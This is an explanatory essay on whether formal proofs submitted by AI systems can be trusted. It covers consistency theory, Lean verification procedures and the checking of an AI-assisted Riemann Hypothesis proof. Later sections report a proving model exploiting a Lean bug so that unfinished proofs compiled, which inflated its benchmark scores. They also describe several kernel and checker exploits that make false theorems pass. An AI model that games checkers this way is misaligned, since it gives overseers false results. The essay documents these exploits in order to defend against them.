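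Proving 1-consistency takes stronger assumptions than proving consistency. ZFC plus the axiom "ZFC is consistent" cannot prove that ZFC is 1-consistent, unless the enlarged system is itself inconsistent. If ZFC is 1-consistent, it does not prove the false Σ1 claim "ZFC is inconsistent", so adding "ZFC is consistent" creates no contradiction. ZFC can prove this implication, so if the enlarged system proved ZFC 1-consistent, it would also prove its own consistency, contrary to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Assuming that an inaccessible cardinal exists is enough to prove ZFC 1-consistent, because the sets below that cardinal form a model of ZFC with the ordinary natural numbers, so every arithmetical theorem of ZFC is true of those numbers.

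### What the usual reasons are worth

A relative consistency proof shows that one system is consistent if another is. For decades, nobody knew whether New Foundations, W. V. Quine's set theory from 1937, was consistent. The project *New Foundations is consistent* built a model of a related system in Lean, and a known theorem, proved on paper, shows that New Foundations is consistent if the related system is. Someone who trusts Lean's theory can now trust that New Foundations is consistent. But a relative consistency proof transfers 1-consistency only if it also matches up the natural numbers of the two systems, as step 2 did for Lean.

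Anyone who believes that PA's axioms are true of the natural numbers has a reason to think that PA is sound, and therefore 1-consistent. The corresponding argument for ZFC relies on a picture of sets built up in endless stages, and inaccessible cardinals extend that picture further. The argument won't persuade someone who doubts the picture, and some able mathematicians have doubted even the part that PA needs. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (Chow, 2018) reports that Vladimir Voevodsky said in a 2010 lecture that he seriously suspected someone might one day find an inconsistency in PA.

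Long use without a contradiction is good evidence that none is easy to find, because several proposed foundations failed quickly. Gottlob Frege published the first volume of his system in 1893, and Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it by 1902. Quine published another system in 1940, and J. Barkley Rosser showed in 1942 that it was inconsistent. William Reinhardt proposed a very strong large cardinal axiom in the late 1960s, and Kenneth Kunen refuted it in 1971 using the axiom of choice. Many more people have used PA and ZFC, for far longer, without finding a contradiction. This record is much weaker evidence that their halting claims are true, since U, which is PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent", would have the same record.

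Agreement among systems is weaker evidence of consistency than it looks. Lean and ZFC with inaccessibles have the same arithmetical theorems because each can model the other, so a contradiction in one would give a contradiction in the other. Their agreement makes a design error in either one less likely, but it cannot reveal a mistake in an idea they share, such as the free use of infinite sets.

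### Nelson's claim that arithmetic is inconsistent

In September 2011 Edward Nelson, a mathematician at Princeton, claimed to have found a contradiction in PA. According to Chow, Nelson also claimed one in a small fragment of the much weaker primitive recursive arithmetic. Baez (2011) called the claim "a long shot" when he reported it in *The Inconsistency of Arithmetic* on 27 September. Terence Tao and Daniel Tausk independently found an error, and Nelson withdrew the claim on 1 October.

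Nelson's outline adapted a proof of Gödel's second theorem by Shira Kritchman and Ran Raz. It uses the *Kolmogorov complexity* of a number, the length of the shortest program that prints it. For any consistent system, there is a limit L such that the system never proves that a particular number has complexity greater than L. If it did, a program shorter than L could search for the first such proof and print the number. Nelson hoped to derive a contradiction while considering only proofs of "fixed rank and level", so that he would not need to assume the system's full consistency. But the search may find a shorter proof whose complexity is higher, and his outline set no bound on how high.

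The episode gives little reason to doubt that PA is consistent. Showing that PA is inconsistent requires deriving a contradiction in it, and Nelson never produced such a derivation. He had only an outline, and by his own account he had barely begun the fully formal proof. When Harvey Friedman asked how a faulty argument could have passed a proof verifier, Nelson replied, as quoted by Raatikainen, that the outline was "only a plan for future work". Raatikainen was not convinced that Tao and Tausk had found the true flaw, but without a derivation, PA's defenders had no contradiction to explain.

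The failure of one serious attack is only modest evidence that PA is consistent, and Nelson continued to call the question an open problem.

### Does accepting a system commit one to its soundness?

Some philosophers try to end the regress by arguing that anyone who accepts a system has already accepted more than its axioms. Solomon Feferman developed this idea, called *implicit commitment*. The commitment is usually to *uniform reflection*, the principle that for every formula φ and number n, if the system proves φ(n), then φ(n) is true. Uniform reflection implies that the system is consistent and 1-consistent.

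Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, derive uniform reflection from two principles. *Invariance* says that if there is an efficient way to turn every proof in one system into a proof in another, and a weak arithmetic can verify this, then the second system carries all the commitments of the first. *Reflection* says that if the weak arithmetic proves that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all axioms, then one is committed to "for every x, φ(x)". The derivation for a system S is short:

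1. For particular numbers y and n, consider the statement "if y codes a proof in S of φ(n), then φ(n)". S proves it. If y does not code such a proof, a calculation shows this, and if y does, S proves φ(n) by that very proof.
2. Add all these statements to S as axioms. They were already theorems, and their proofs are easy to construct, so by Invariance the commitments stay the same.
3. By Reflection, one is committed to the general statement that for every y and n, if y codes a proof of φ(n), then φ(n). This is uniform reflection.

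Someone who distrusts induction can resist at step 3, which passes from each particular case to all of them at once.

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only what a person who accepts S should also accept. It gives no evidence for S, because accepting a doubtful system does not make it more reliable. For example, anyone who accepts U is committed to U's consistency, but U proves its own inconsistency, so accepting U is incoherent.

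A related defence uses Crispin Wright's idea that people are entitled to rely on some assumptions without proof, when any justification would need assumptions no more secure. *Minimising disquotational truth* (Brocci and Leigh, 2026) discusses earlier work that requires such assumptions to be *trustworthy*. A theory is trustworthy if it is consistent with its own reflection principles. U fails this condition, but some false theories meet it. If ZFC is consistent, one example is PA plus "ZFC is inconsistent", whose added axiom is a false halting claim. ZFC plus "ZFC is inconsistent" is then also consistent, and it proves that the axioms of the example theory, and hence all its theorems, hold for the natural numbers. It therefore proves that theory's reflection principles, so the theory is consistent with them. Trustworthiness in this sense is much more useful for rejecting axioms than for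 accepting them.

### What a logical inductor learns about PA

Confidence based on experience can be made precise. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as a slow process lists theorems. The paper treats each probability as the price of a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true. A sequence of prices is a *logical inductor* if no efficiently computable strategy for trading at those prices can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

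Suppose that PA is consistent and the process lists its theorems. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's probability on day n that PA has no contradiction of f(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1 as n increases. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that this is unimpressive, because an algorithm could achieve it by treating PA as consistent until a contradiction turns up. A harder result is that, given an efficiently generated list of inconsistent theories, their inductor comes to assign the nth theory a high probability of inconsistency by about day n, even if the shortest contradiction is far too long to have been found by then.

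The probability of the general statement "PA is consistent" settles strictly between 0 and 1, as it does for every statement that PA neither proves nor refutes. The probability is a market price, and if it approached 0, a trader could buy one share once the price fell below 50 cents, another once it fell below 25 cents, and so on. The total cost would never exceed a dollar, while the possible winnings would grow without limit because PA would never refute the statement. The reverse strategy keeps the price from approaching 1.

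This falls short of a proof in several ways. The guarantee concerns the long run, so someone could replace all the inductor's probabilities on day 23 with nonsense without violating the definition. It also assumes that PA is consistent, so an observer cannot use it to establish PA's consistency. The same theorem holds for every consistent theory with computable axioms, including U. An inductor would come to assign just as high a probability to U having no short contradiction, even though U proves a false halting claim. Like a century of use, logical induction supports consistency within any given length but doesn't distinguish 1-consistent systems from those that are merely consistent.

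### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and a human-level reasoning system at the same time. They call a system *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know". It is *trusted* by a group of people if they assume, for whatever reason, that it is accurate. It is a *human-level reasoning system* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

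Let A be an AI system that judges whether programs halt on every input. The proof constructs a program G, which takes a program P and a record T of A's work on P. G checks whether T is a possible record and ends with the verdict that P always halts. If so, G runs P on the input (P, T) and returns a different output from P's. Otherwise, G halts at once.

If A is accurate, G halts on every input, because it runs P only after A has correctly found that P always halts. People who trust A can therefore prove that G always halts. But A can never give that verdict, because if it did, with record T, then G on the input (G, T) would have to return an output different from its own. Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results for planning and for searching finite graphs, and for systems that give roughly calibrated probabilities.

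The theorem is correct, but it establishes less than the term "human-level" suggests. The human proof assumes that A is accurate, which acts as a reflection principle for A. A may be able to prove "if A is accurate, then G always halts", and lacks only the assumption that A is accurate, which it would need to conclude that G always halts. The people have one more axiom than A, but need not be better at reasoning. If some program reproduced a particular person's judgements, the same construction would produce a problem that this person could not solve but an observer who trusted them could.

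Panigrahy and Sharan say that they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior in general, and that an accurate system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also say that giving A the missing axiom would not remove the limitation, because the improved system would fail on a new version of G. None of this is a reason for a judge to reject A's answers. But the theorem shows that "A is accurate" is an extra assumption that A's own answers cannot establish, so the judge needs other evidence for it.

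### Rules for axioms proposed by an AI system

Suppose an AI submits a proof and says that it needs a new axiom. The judge can apply these rules:

1. *Turn the axiom into a hypothesis.* A proof uses only finitely many axioms, so the AI can prove "if these new statements hold, then the theorem holds" from the standard axioms. The checker then confirms the implication, and later users can see the condition.
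2. *Ask for an interpretation in an accepted system.* If the interpretation turns the new axioms into theorems and keeps the same natural numbers, as Gödel's constructible universe does for the axiom of choice, the new system proves no additional arithmetic.
3. *Match the evidence to the claim.* If the AI can prove only that the new system is consistent relative to ZFC, the judge may accept its Π1 theorems on the strength of ZFC's consistency, but not its halting claims.
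4. *Reject an axiom that conflicts with its own reflection principles.* A system that proves its own inconsistency fails immediately. Passing the test is no reason to accept the axiom.
5. *Give little weight to the AI's own failure to find a contradiction.* Other people and other AI systems should get the exact axiom and time to attack it, remembering that Frege's system lasted nine years.
6. *Judge combinations afresh.* Axioms that are each consistent with ZFC may still contradict each other, so a proof that uses two of them needs evidence for both together.

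## How to check that a submitted proof is a proof

A judge who accepts Lean's theory still has to check whether an AI's submitted files contain a proof in that theory. Everyday use of Lean guards mainly against honest mistakes, so files from an AI system need stricter checks. Each check is needed because of how Lean turns text into a proof.

### From source text to kernel

In Lean's type theory, every statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. An expression for such an object is called a *proof term*. For example, a proof of "p and q" is a pair (a, b), where a proves p and b proves q. A proof of "if p and q, then q and p" is a function that turns each such pair into a proof of "q and p", such as the function that sends (a, b) to (b, a).

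People rarely write proof terms by hand. They write source text that contains the statement and some commands, called *tactics*, such as "simplify" or "try every case". The *elaborator*, a large program that users can extend, runs the tactics and builds the proof term.

The kernel then checks the term. In the example, it finds that (b, a) has the type "q and p" and compares this type with the statement. If a faulty tactic had produced the function that returns (a, b) unchanged, the kernel would have found the type "p and q" and rejected the proof. Lean's documentation notes that bugs in tactics therefore do not threaten the soundness of the whole system. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* compares the kernel to an auditor, who can check that the accounts balance without knowing the business.

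The elaborator also translates the statement, and the kernel can't detect whether the translation preserves the intended meaning. If an imported file has changed the meaning of a symbol, the kernel correctly checks a proof of the changed claim. So the judge has to trust the elaborator's translation of the statement, though not its translation of the proof.

Running the elaborator is also risky. Tactics are programs, and a submission can include new ones, so compiling it runs its author's code. That code can delete files, or use Lean's internal functions to add a theorem to the list of accepted theorems without the kernel checking it.

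Lean stores the results in compiled files. A program called lean4export can turn these into a text file that contains only definitions, statements and proof terms. Checkers written by other developers read this file without running any of the author's code. An error in the exporter could corrupt a valid proof but could not make an invalid one pass, because the checker examines the exported proof. The exporter could still garble a statement, so the judge has to trust it to export statements correctly.

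### The procedure for an untrusted author

The June 2026 edition of Lean's reference manual, for version 4.31.0, distinguishes honest submissions from malicious ones and counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This classification doesn't presuppose bad intentions, because a system that developers reward for passing a check may learn to pass it without a proof.

The judge first writes the intended statement in a separate file, the *challenge*, with a placeholder for the proof. This has to happen before anyone compiles the submission on the same machine. Otherwise, the submission's code might already have altered the challenge, according to a copy on ecosyste.ms of the instructions for the tool comparator.

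The submission then has to be compiled in isolation. Comparator compiles it in a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach, and Comparator's instructions rule out running the tool from an account with special privileges. According to the Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a project's files record exactly which versions of Lean and its libraries the code uses, so other people can compile it too.

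A large submission can be difficult to compile. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, describes his attempt to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His own machine ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. That machine was sufficient, but a judge who suspected the author would want to use one supplied by someone else.

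Once the code compiles, Lean can list every axiom on which a theorem depends. Three are standard:

- `propext` says that two statements are equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` says that related objects become equal when one groups objects by that relation.
- `Classical.choice` supplies an object of any type that has one.

Any other axiom needs an explanation. The keyword `sorry` stands in for an unfinished proof, and Lean records it as an axiom called `sorryAx`. `sorryAx` appears in the listing even if the gap is in a minor lemma that the main theorem uses. Lean's editor can still show two blue check marks beside the main theorem, because they cover only that theorem's own proof.

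The judge should also refuse *native evaluation*, in which Lean compiles a calculation to machine code, runs it and adopts the answer as an axiom. This is faster than having the kernel work through, say, a million cases, but the judge then has to trust Lean's compiler and any faster code that somebody has substituted for a library function. The substitute is supposed to give the same answers as the original, but a dishonest author could write one that doesn't. Since version 4.29.0, each native calculation made with Lean's usual tactics adds its own axiom to the list. Outside checkers can't repeat these calculations, because they have no access to the compiler.

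The axiom list does not show whether the kernel checked the proof. The program lean4checker reads the compiled files and checks every declaration with a fresh copy of the kernel, which exposes any invalid theorem that the author's code added without a kernel check. It assumes that the compiled files are validly structured, so a skilled attacker might still defeat it with deliberately damaged files.

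A submission can replay successfully and still prove something other than what the judge asked for. Comparator and an older tool, SafeVerify, check for this. Comparator exports the proof from the sandbox, validates and replays the exported file outside the sandbox, and checks that the proved statements match the challenge. It can also pass the proof to nanoda, a checker that other developers wrote in the programming language Rust.

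The usual reason for running several checkers, given by Hindustan Times, is that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Several checkers protect well against programming errors but less well against misunderstandings of Lean's theory, because people who work from the same description can make the same mistake.

| Step | Faults it catches | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Write the challenge before compiling the submission | Later changes to the target, once a tool compares the two | A mistake in the challenge itself |
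| Compile in isolation | Code that attacks the judge's files or copy of Lean | Invalid proofs, and code that escapes the sandbox |
| List the axioms and refuse all but the standard three | Extra axioms, unfinished lemmas, native evaluation | Theorems added without a kernel check |
| Replay in a fresh kernel | Invalid theorems added without a kernel check | Damaged compiled files, bugs in the kernel, a proof of the wrong statement |
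| Compare with the challenge, using comparator or SafeVerify | A different statement under the right name, altered definitions | A challenge that doesn't express the intended claim |
| Run independent checkers | A bug in only some of the checkers | A bug they all share, a flaw in Lean's logic |

According to the manual, someone who completes every step still has to assume that Lean's logic is sound, that the sandbox and comparator work, that the checkers don't all share a bug, and that the challenge matches what its author meant. The manual recommends this much effort only for high-risk cases, such as "unaligned AI" and proof competitions with large rewards.

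### How OEIS Open accepted its proofs

*OEIS OPEN* (Adamczewski, 2026), a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, applies the procedure to hundreds of proofs. It gave language models 492 open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. Other researchers had already stated the conjectures in Lean. For each one, a model could submit either a proof or a refutation.

Each model could run any command on its own copy of Lean, so it could have tampered with the library or with the file containing the conjecture. Adamczewski therefore split every attempt across three isolated environments without network access. The model worked in the first, and only its source text left it. Compiling that text could run hostile code, so a clean copy of Lean compiled it in a second environment. SafeVerify then checked the compiled file in the third, where none of that code had run.

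SafeVerify replays the submitted proof through a fresh kernel and compares the submission with a trusted copy of the conjecture. The theorem must have the same name and the same statement after translation into Lean's core language. Every definition in the trusted copy must be unchanged in the submission, because a model could otherwise make a conjecture trivial by redefining one of its terms. SafeVerify also rejects proofs that use any axiom beyond the three standard ones.

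SafeVerify credited Claude Opus 4.8, the most successful model on the full set, with solving 147 conjectures. Adamczewski then ran all the model's submissions through comparator, which did not confirm the solutions to five of these conjectures but accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of time or memory. This changed the total to 144.

The difference is small, but it affects five results. Adamczewski attributes their failure to an unusual defect in how the conjectures were written in Lean, so the failures are not evidence that the model cheated. A judge who wants to use one of these results should treat it as unconfirmed until someone repairs the statement and checks a proof of it. The cross-check covered only Claude Opus 4.8, but Adamczewski plans to use comparator for future versions.

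The two recovered proofs show that a checker has not found an error just because it stops at a limit. The judge should ask why it stopped and, if possible, run it again with a higher limit.

Checking every proof with the same kernel also has an advantage over writing a checking program for each problem. According to Adamczewski, another Epoch benchmark that used separate programs had to drop two problems in July 2026 because their programs could not reliably recognise correct solutions. With formal proofs, a fault in the kernel could affect hundreds of problems, but many people have reason to look for one. OEIS Open's original verdicts relied on Lean's own kernel and did not use an independently written one.

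### Checkers with correctness proofs

An independent checker may have bugs of its own, so some developers prove theirs correct. A correctness proof may show that the checker accepts a text only if the text is a proof in the theory. This rules out programming errors, but the theory could still be inconsistent. A correctness proof may instead show that whatever the checker accepts is true in some mathematical structure, usually one built from sets. This also rules out inconsistency, but only for someone who accepts the axioms needed to build the structure.

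Candle is the most complete example outside Lean. Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen and colleagues presented it in 2022 as a verified version of the proof assistant HOL Light. They proved, down to the machine code, that every theorem it produces is valid in higher-order logic, so users don't have to trust a compiler. They did the proof in HOL4, another proof assistant with essentially the same logic. Because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the correctness theorem has to assume something beyond that logic, namely that a suitable universe of sets exists. Users also have to trust the hardware and HOL4's check of the proof. Candle reads HOL Light proofs, so it can't check a Lean proof directly.

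The Lean4Lean project aims at something similar for Lean. *Lean4Lean* describes a complete checker that can verify all of Mathlib and is between 20% and 50% slower than the official kernel. The checker is written in Lean, so its developer can use Lean to prove theorems about it. The paper reports a correctness proof for only parts of the kernel. Using Lean to check a proof about a Lean checker is somewhat circular, since a bug in the official kernel might let a false correctness theorem through. But the bug would do harm only if it hid a real error in the new checker, which is unlikely if the bug is in an unrelated part of the official kernel.

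In their statement on the Riemann Hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities cited correctness proofs for two checkers, con-leche and con-ron. They described these proofs as "relative to set theory" but did not specify which set theory. If the checkers handle the whole of Lean's theory, that set theory has to be stronger than ZFC with any fixed finite number of inaccessible cardinals, because Lean proves each of those theories consistent. Lean's compiler builds con-leche, and a proof about con-leche's source code doesn't cover errors the compiler introduces. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* also credits nanoda with a correctness proof, but the communities mention one only for con-leche and con-ron.

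A correctness proof also applies to a particular version of a program. When Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran the versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 on the Riemann Hypothesis proof, both returned no verdict because the proof uses a kind of definition they did not support. A newer version of con-leche handled the definition and accepted the proof. A checker should decline a proof that contains something it cannot handle, and this is not evidence against the proof.

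### The Riemann Hypothesis proof

Alpöge's proof has been checked more extensively than any other AI-generated proof covered here, and it met most of the conditions that the Lean manual sets for an untrusted author. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that added a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib more than a year before Alpöge's announcement, so he didn't choose the wording of the claim.

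In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) published the results of his checks as they arrived on 20 November. All the modules, the separate files that make up the submission, compiled without errors. He also found that the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official copies, which rules out a doctored library. The exported proof file was about 61.6 gigabytes.

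The main checks, as Sutherland and the two communities reported them, were these:

| What was checked | Program | Reported by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axioms behind the five main theorems | Lean | Sutherland | Only the standard three |
| Every module, one at a time | Official kernel | Sutherland | All accepted |
| Every module, one at a time | lean4lean | Sutherland | All accepted, five of them after he raised a step limit |
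| Full export | nanoda | Sutherland | Accepted in about 28 minutes |
| Full export | con-leche | Sutherland | Accepted in just over 3 minutes |
| Full export | con-ron | Lean and Mathlib communities | Accepted |
| Full export | Official kernel | Lean and Mathlib communities | Accepted, though Sutherland's own run was unfinished |
| Match with Mathlib's statement | comparator and con-leche | Lean and Mathlib communities | Both found an exact match |

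Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a programming tool from Alpöge's employer, Anthropic. Readers who distrust Anthropic don't have to rely on his machine or his tools, because he published the exported proof, the commands and digital fingerprints of the files. ENTER.CO reports that a rebuild on a machine without a network connection reproduced the export byte for byte. According to Sutherland, the con-leche check needs about 50 gigabytes of memory and takes less than four minutes with 64 processor threads.

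On 21 November the communities listed Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export, but *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that on 22 November Sutherland's log still showed the official kernel's run on the full export and an end-to-end run of comparator as unfinished. Both accounts can be right if someone else had already completed the kernel run, which is slow because the official kernel uses only one processor thread. It is unconfirmed whether Sutherland's two runs ever finished. A failure would be surprising, since the same kernel had accepted every module separately and two independent checkers had accepted the whole export.

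### What people have said about the proof since

Alpöge said in his announcement, quoted at length in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, that he and Claude had "formalized the arguments without assumptions". The list of axioms confirms this. He also said that the method proves the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis and that he expected it to prove the Extended one. The checks support a narrower claim. The code proves the original hypothesis and the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the one Riemann studied, but it doesn't cover broader families.

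Three days later Alpöge said he had been joking when he put the length of the written argument at more than 250,000 pages. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes him on the formal proof: "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles." Untidy code is no reason to doubt the theorem, because the kernel checks an unnecessary lemma like any other, and a correct one does no harm.

Length makes it harder to see why the theorem is true. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions, also made with Claude. One has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable, and the other has about 76,000. Both prove the same results as the original. The next day Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo said he had finished checking the compact version and that the checking programs had found no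 errors. These versions add some evidence that the proof is correct, because a trick that exploited a fault in a checker would have had to survive two rewritings, and it would be easier to spot in 76,000 lines than in 17 million.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof has one hard part, an estimate of certain sums over prime numbers, and that better-understood methods lead from the estimate to the hypothesis. The project behind the paper took the estimate as an explicit assumption and confirmed with two kernels that it implies the hypothesis. With the proof divided this way, mathematicians know where to look for the new ideas. The complete proof, including the estimate, has passed the machine checks, but the project checked only some of the estimate's components individually.

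Rubinstein has also been writing an explanation for human readers with the help of several AI models. The 22 November version is 265 pages long and still lacks readable proofs of several intermediate results. A complete version would also be useful evidence, since a mathematician who followed it would not be relying on Lean's logic or on any checker.

The Association for Human Mathematics, in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), objected that no human could claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician could confirm "with full certainty" that it was correct. The objection about certainty is true but weak, because long conventional proofs can't be confirmed with full certainty either. According to Xataka, twelve referees spent four years on Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about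 the densest way to stack spheres, and said they were only 99% sure of it. Hales then spent more than a decade on a formal proof. The objection about understanding is stronger. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understands it yet, according to ENTER.CO. Xataka reports that Sutherland put the chance that something is amiss at "approximately zero", though this is an expert's judgement and not a calculated probability.

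According to unwire.hk, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, and a successful run of a proof checker meets none of these requirements.

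## How proof checkers have been fooled

In 2026, people and AI models found several ways to make Lean's checking programs accept false theorems. These faults put hardly any honest proofs at risk, but they matter when judging AI proofs because a system rewarded for accepted proofs may look for them.

### What a kernel bug does to a theorem

Lean has a statement called `False`, which should have no proof. If a bug lets the kernel accept a proof of it, the system the kernel enforces is inconsistent, even if the theory on paper is consistent. An inconsistent system is worse than U (PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent"), whose Π1 theorems are all true. Such a kernel can accept a proof of any claim, including a false claim that a program never reaches a bad state.

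A bug in the kernel doesn't change Lean's theory, however, so a proof that follows the theory's rules is still a proof. Anyone can run a proof through the repaired kernel, and if the kernel accepts it, the proof didn't depend on the bug. Frege had no such remedy when Russell found a contradiction in his system, because the contradiction followed from the axioms themselves.

An honest author is unlikely to trigger a kernel bug by accident, because doing so usually takes input that nobody would write for any other purpose. Rewarding a model for accepted proofs encourages it to produce such input. One bug that lets the model derive `False` is enough, because any statement then follows in one more step, including the Riemann Hypothesis or its negation. The list of axioms the proof uses won't reveal the problem, since it doesn't record kernel bugs.

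### A gap that the compiler did not report

A bad proof can also be accepted without a bug in the kernel. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a pair of models that write Lean proofs. According to its technical report, the smaller model sometimes exploited a bug in the interface of Lean 4.9.0. The bug involved `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a useful lemma and leaves a gap in the proof. Lean should then warn that the proof contains `sorry`, its placeholder for a missing argument. Under certain conditions the warning did not appear, and the unfinished proof compiled.

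Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, measured how much this inflated the model's score on PutnamBench, a set of 659 problems from an undergraduate competition. They generated proofs by requesting many complete ones and by running a tree search, which spends more of its attempts on plans that have already led to proofs that compile. They then used Lean to list the axioms behind every proof that compiled, and discarded the proofs that depended on `sorryAx`, the axiom that records a gap.

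| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Solved after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete proofs | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Complete proofs | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

At 128 attempts, more than two fifths of the apparent solutions were worthless both with and without tree search, and the two shares were about the same. Vamshi and Yang do not blame the search, and these results support them. The search gave the model more chances to use a trick it already had.

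Two other proving models produced no such solutions on any of the study's four benchmarks. DeepSeek's model also failed to make the trick work on two sets of physics problems, perhaps because its knowledge of the surrounding Lean code that the trick needs was too limited.

The trick still worked in Lean 4.15.0, six versions after the one in which DeepSeek reported it. Even without a repair, a judge can expose the gap with one command that lists the axioms a proof depends on. Searching the source for the word `sorry`, the standard test in the software that Vamshi and Yang used, does not expose it. They caution that their audit relies on Lean's own record of dependencies, so it would not have revealed a kernel bug.

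### Fast code that disagrees with the logic

Proof assistants use fast code for common operations, and a contradiction can arise if the code and the logical definition give different answers. On 4 January 2026, the mathematician James Hanson exploited this to produce a short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, which he presented in the forum post *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026). A program inside his submission gave Lean's kernel a number whose representation in memory was malformed, so that it matched no natural number. The kernel's fast arithmetic then gave contradictory answers about whether that number exceeded a certain limit. Lean listed only one axiom for the theorem, one of the standard three.

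The bad proof passed both lean4checker and SafeVerify because they read Lean's compiled files, which preserved the malformed number. It failed in comparator, which writes the proof out as text and reads the text back. The text contained an ordinary number, so the contradiction disappeared. SafeVerify's maintainer published a fix about five and a half hours after Hanson's post.

Henrik Böving, one of comparator's developers, replied that the problem went well beyond numbers. In everyday use, Lean assumes a well-meaning user and takes shortcuts to run faster. An attacker who can put arbitrary data into its memory can fool it in many ways, and Böving thought the only consistent defence was never to load the attacker's compiled files. He suspected that Rocq's kernel had a similar weakness.

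Outside the kernel, the support code that compiled Lean programs use, called the runtime, can also fail. In April 2026 Kiran Gopinathan tested a version of the compression library zlib that someone had proved correct in Lean. He used fuzzing, feeding the program large numbers of odd inputs until something broke. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, he reports finding a buffer overflow, in which a program goes beyond the memory set aside for it. The fault was in Lean's runtime, which the correctness proof did not cover.

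Another false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, distinct from Anthropic's genuine one, became public in September. The security company Trail of Bits was testing a code-review method with GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, when it found a mismatch between the logical definition and the compiled code of the function that extracts part of a text string. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that, for a one-byte piece at an extremely distant position, the logical definition gives the empty string, while the compiled code returned the whole original. Native evaluation accepts the compiled code's answer as an axiom, so a proof could use both answers to derive a contradiction.

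Lean's editor showed blue check marks beside the theorem. The kernel had correctly checked the deduction, but the deduction relied on a false axiom. That axiom appeared in the axiom list next to the three standard ones, so a judge following Lean's published guidance would have rejected the proof immediately. Lean's contributors merged a fix for the unsafe use of memory about three hours after the report, and removed the remaining mismatch within five days.

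### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Faults in the kernel are more serious, and AI models turned out to be good at finding them. In March 2026 the computer scientist Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6 to hunt for proofs of `False`, with some success. In July Patrick Hulin found a bug in Lean's official kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel didn't check whether certain hidden values contained leftover variables, which have no meaning outside the place they came from. Lean's developers released version 4.32.1 on 22 July to fix the bug. According to Lean (2026), an attacker could use it only by running code in the same process as the kernel. Such code could already plant a false theorem in cruder ways. The bug did not affect comparator.

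Three days later, Ramana Kumar published what looked like a complete Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. Kumar had helped create Candle, the verified version of HOL Light, and released the disproof around the launch of his company, which uses Candle. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, the main checker from outside the Lean project. The axiom list showed nothing unusual.

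On 28 July Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of `False` and reported the bug. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, submitted a fix within the hour. De Moura later explained the bug in a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

The bug was in the handling of *inductive types*. An author defines such a type by listing the ways to build its objects. The natural numbers, for example, consist of zero and the successor of each number. In a *nested* inductive type, the new type appears inside another one, as when each node of a tree holds a list of smaller trees. To check a nested type, the kernel generates a simpler auxiliary type. If the outer type had a parameter that none of its objects used, the auxiliary type omitted it. The kernel then never checked the expression given for that parameter, so an author could use a nonsensical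 one.

Lean's elaborator does examine the parameter, so the same definition written as ordinary source text would have produced an error message. Kumar's files bypassed the elaborator by sending the definition directly to the kernel. According to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.2, Comparator gave no protection because the nonsensical expression survives export as text.

nanoda did examine the neglected parameter, but it had an unrelated bug. When an expression extracts a component from a structured object, the checker has to confirm that the object is of the right type, and nanoda didn't compare the types' names. The disproof contained, in exactly the place that Lean's kernel ignored, an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted. Jeremy Chen had reported nanoda's bug independently, and its developer fixed it a week before Gopinathan reported the one in Lean. A judge using the latest nanoda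 would have seen the disproof fail.

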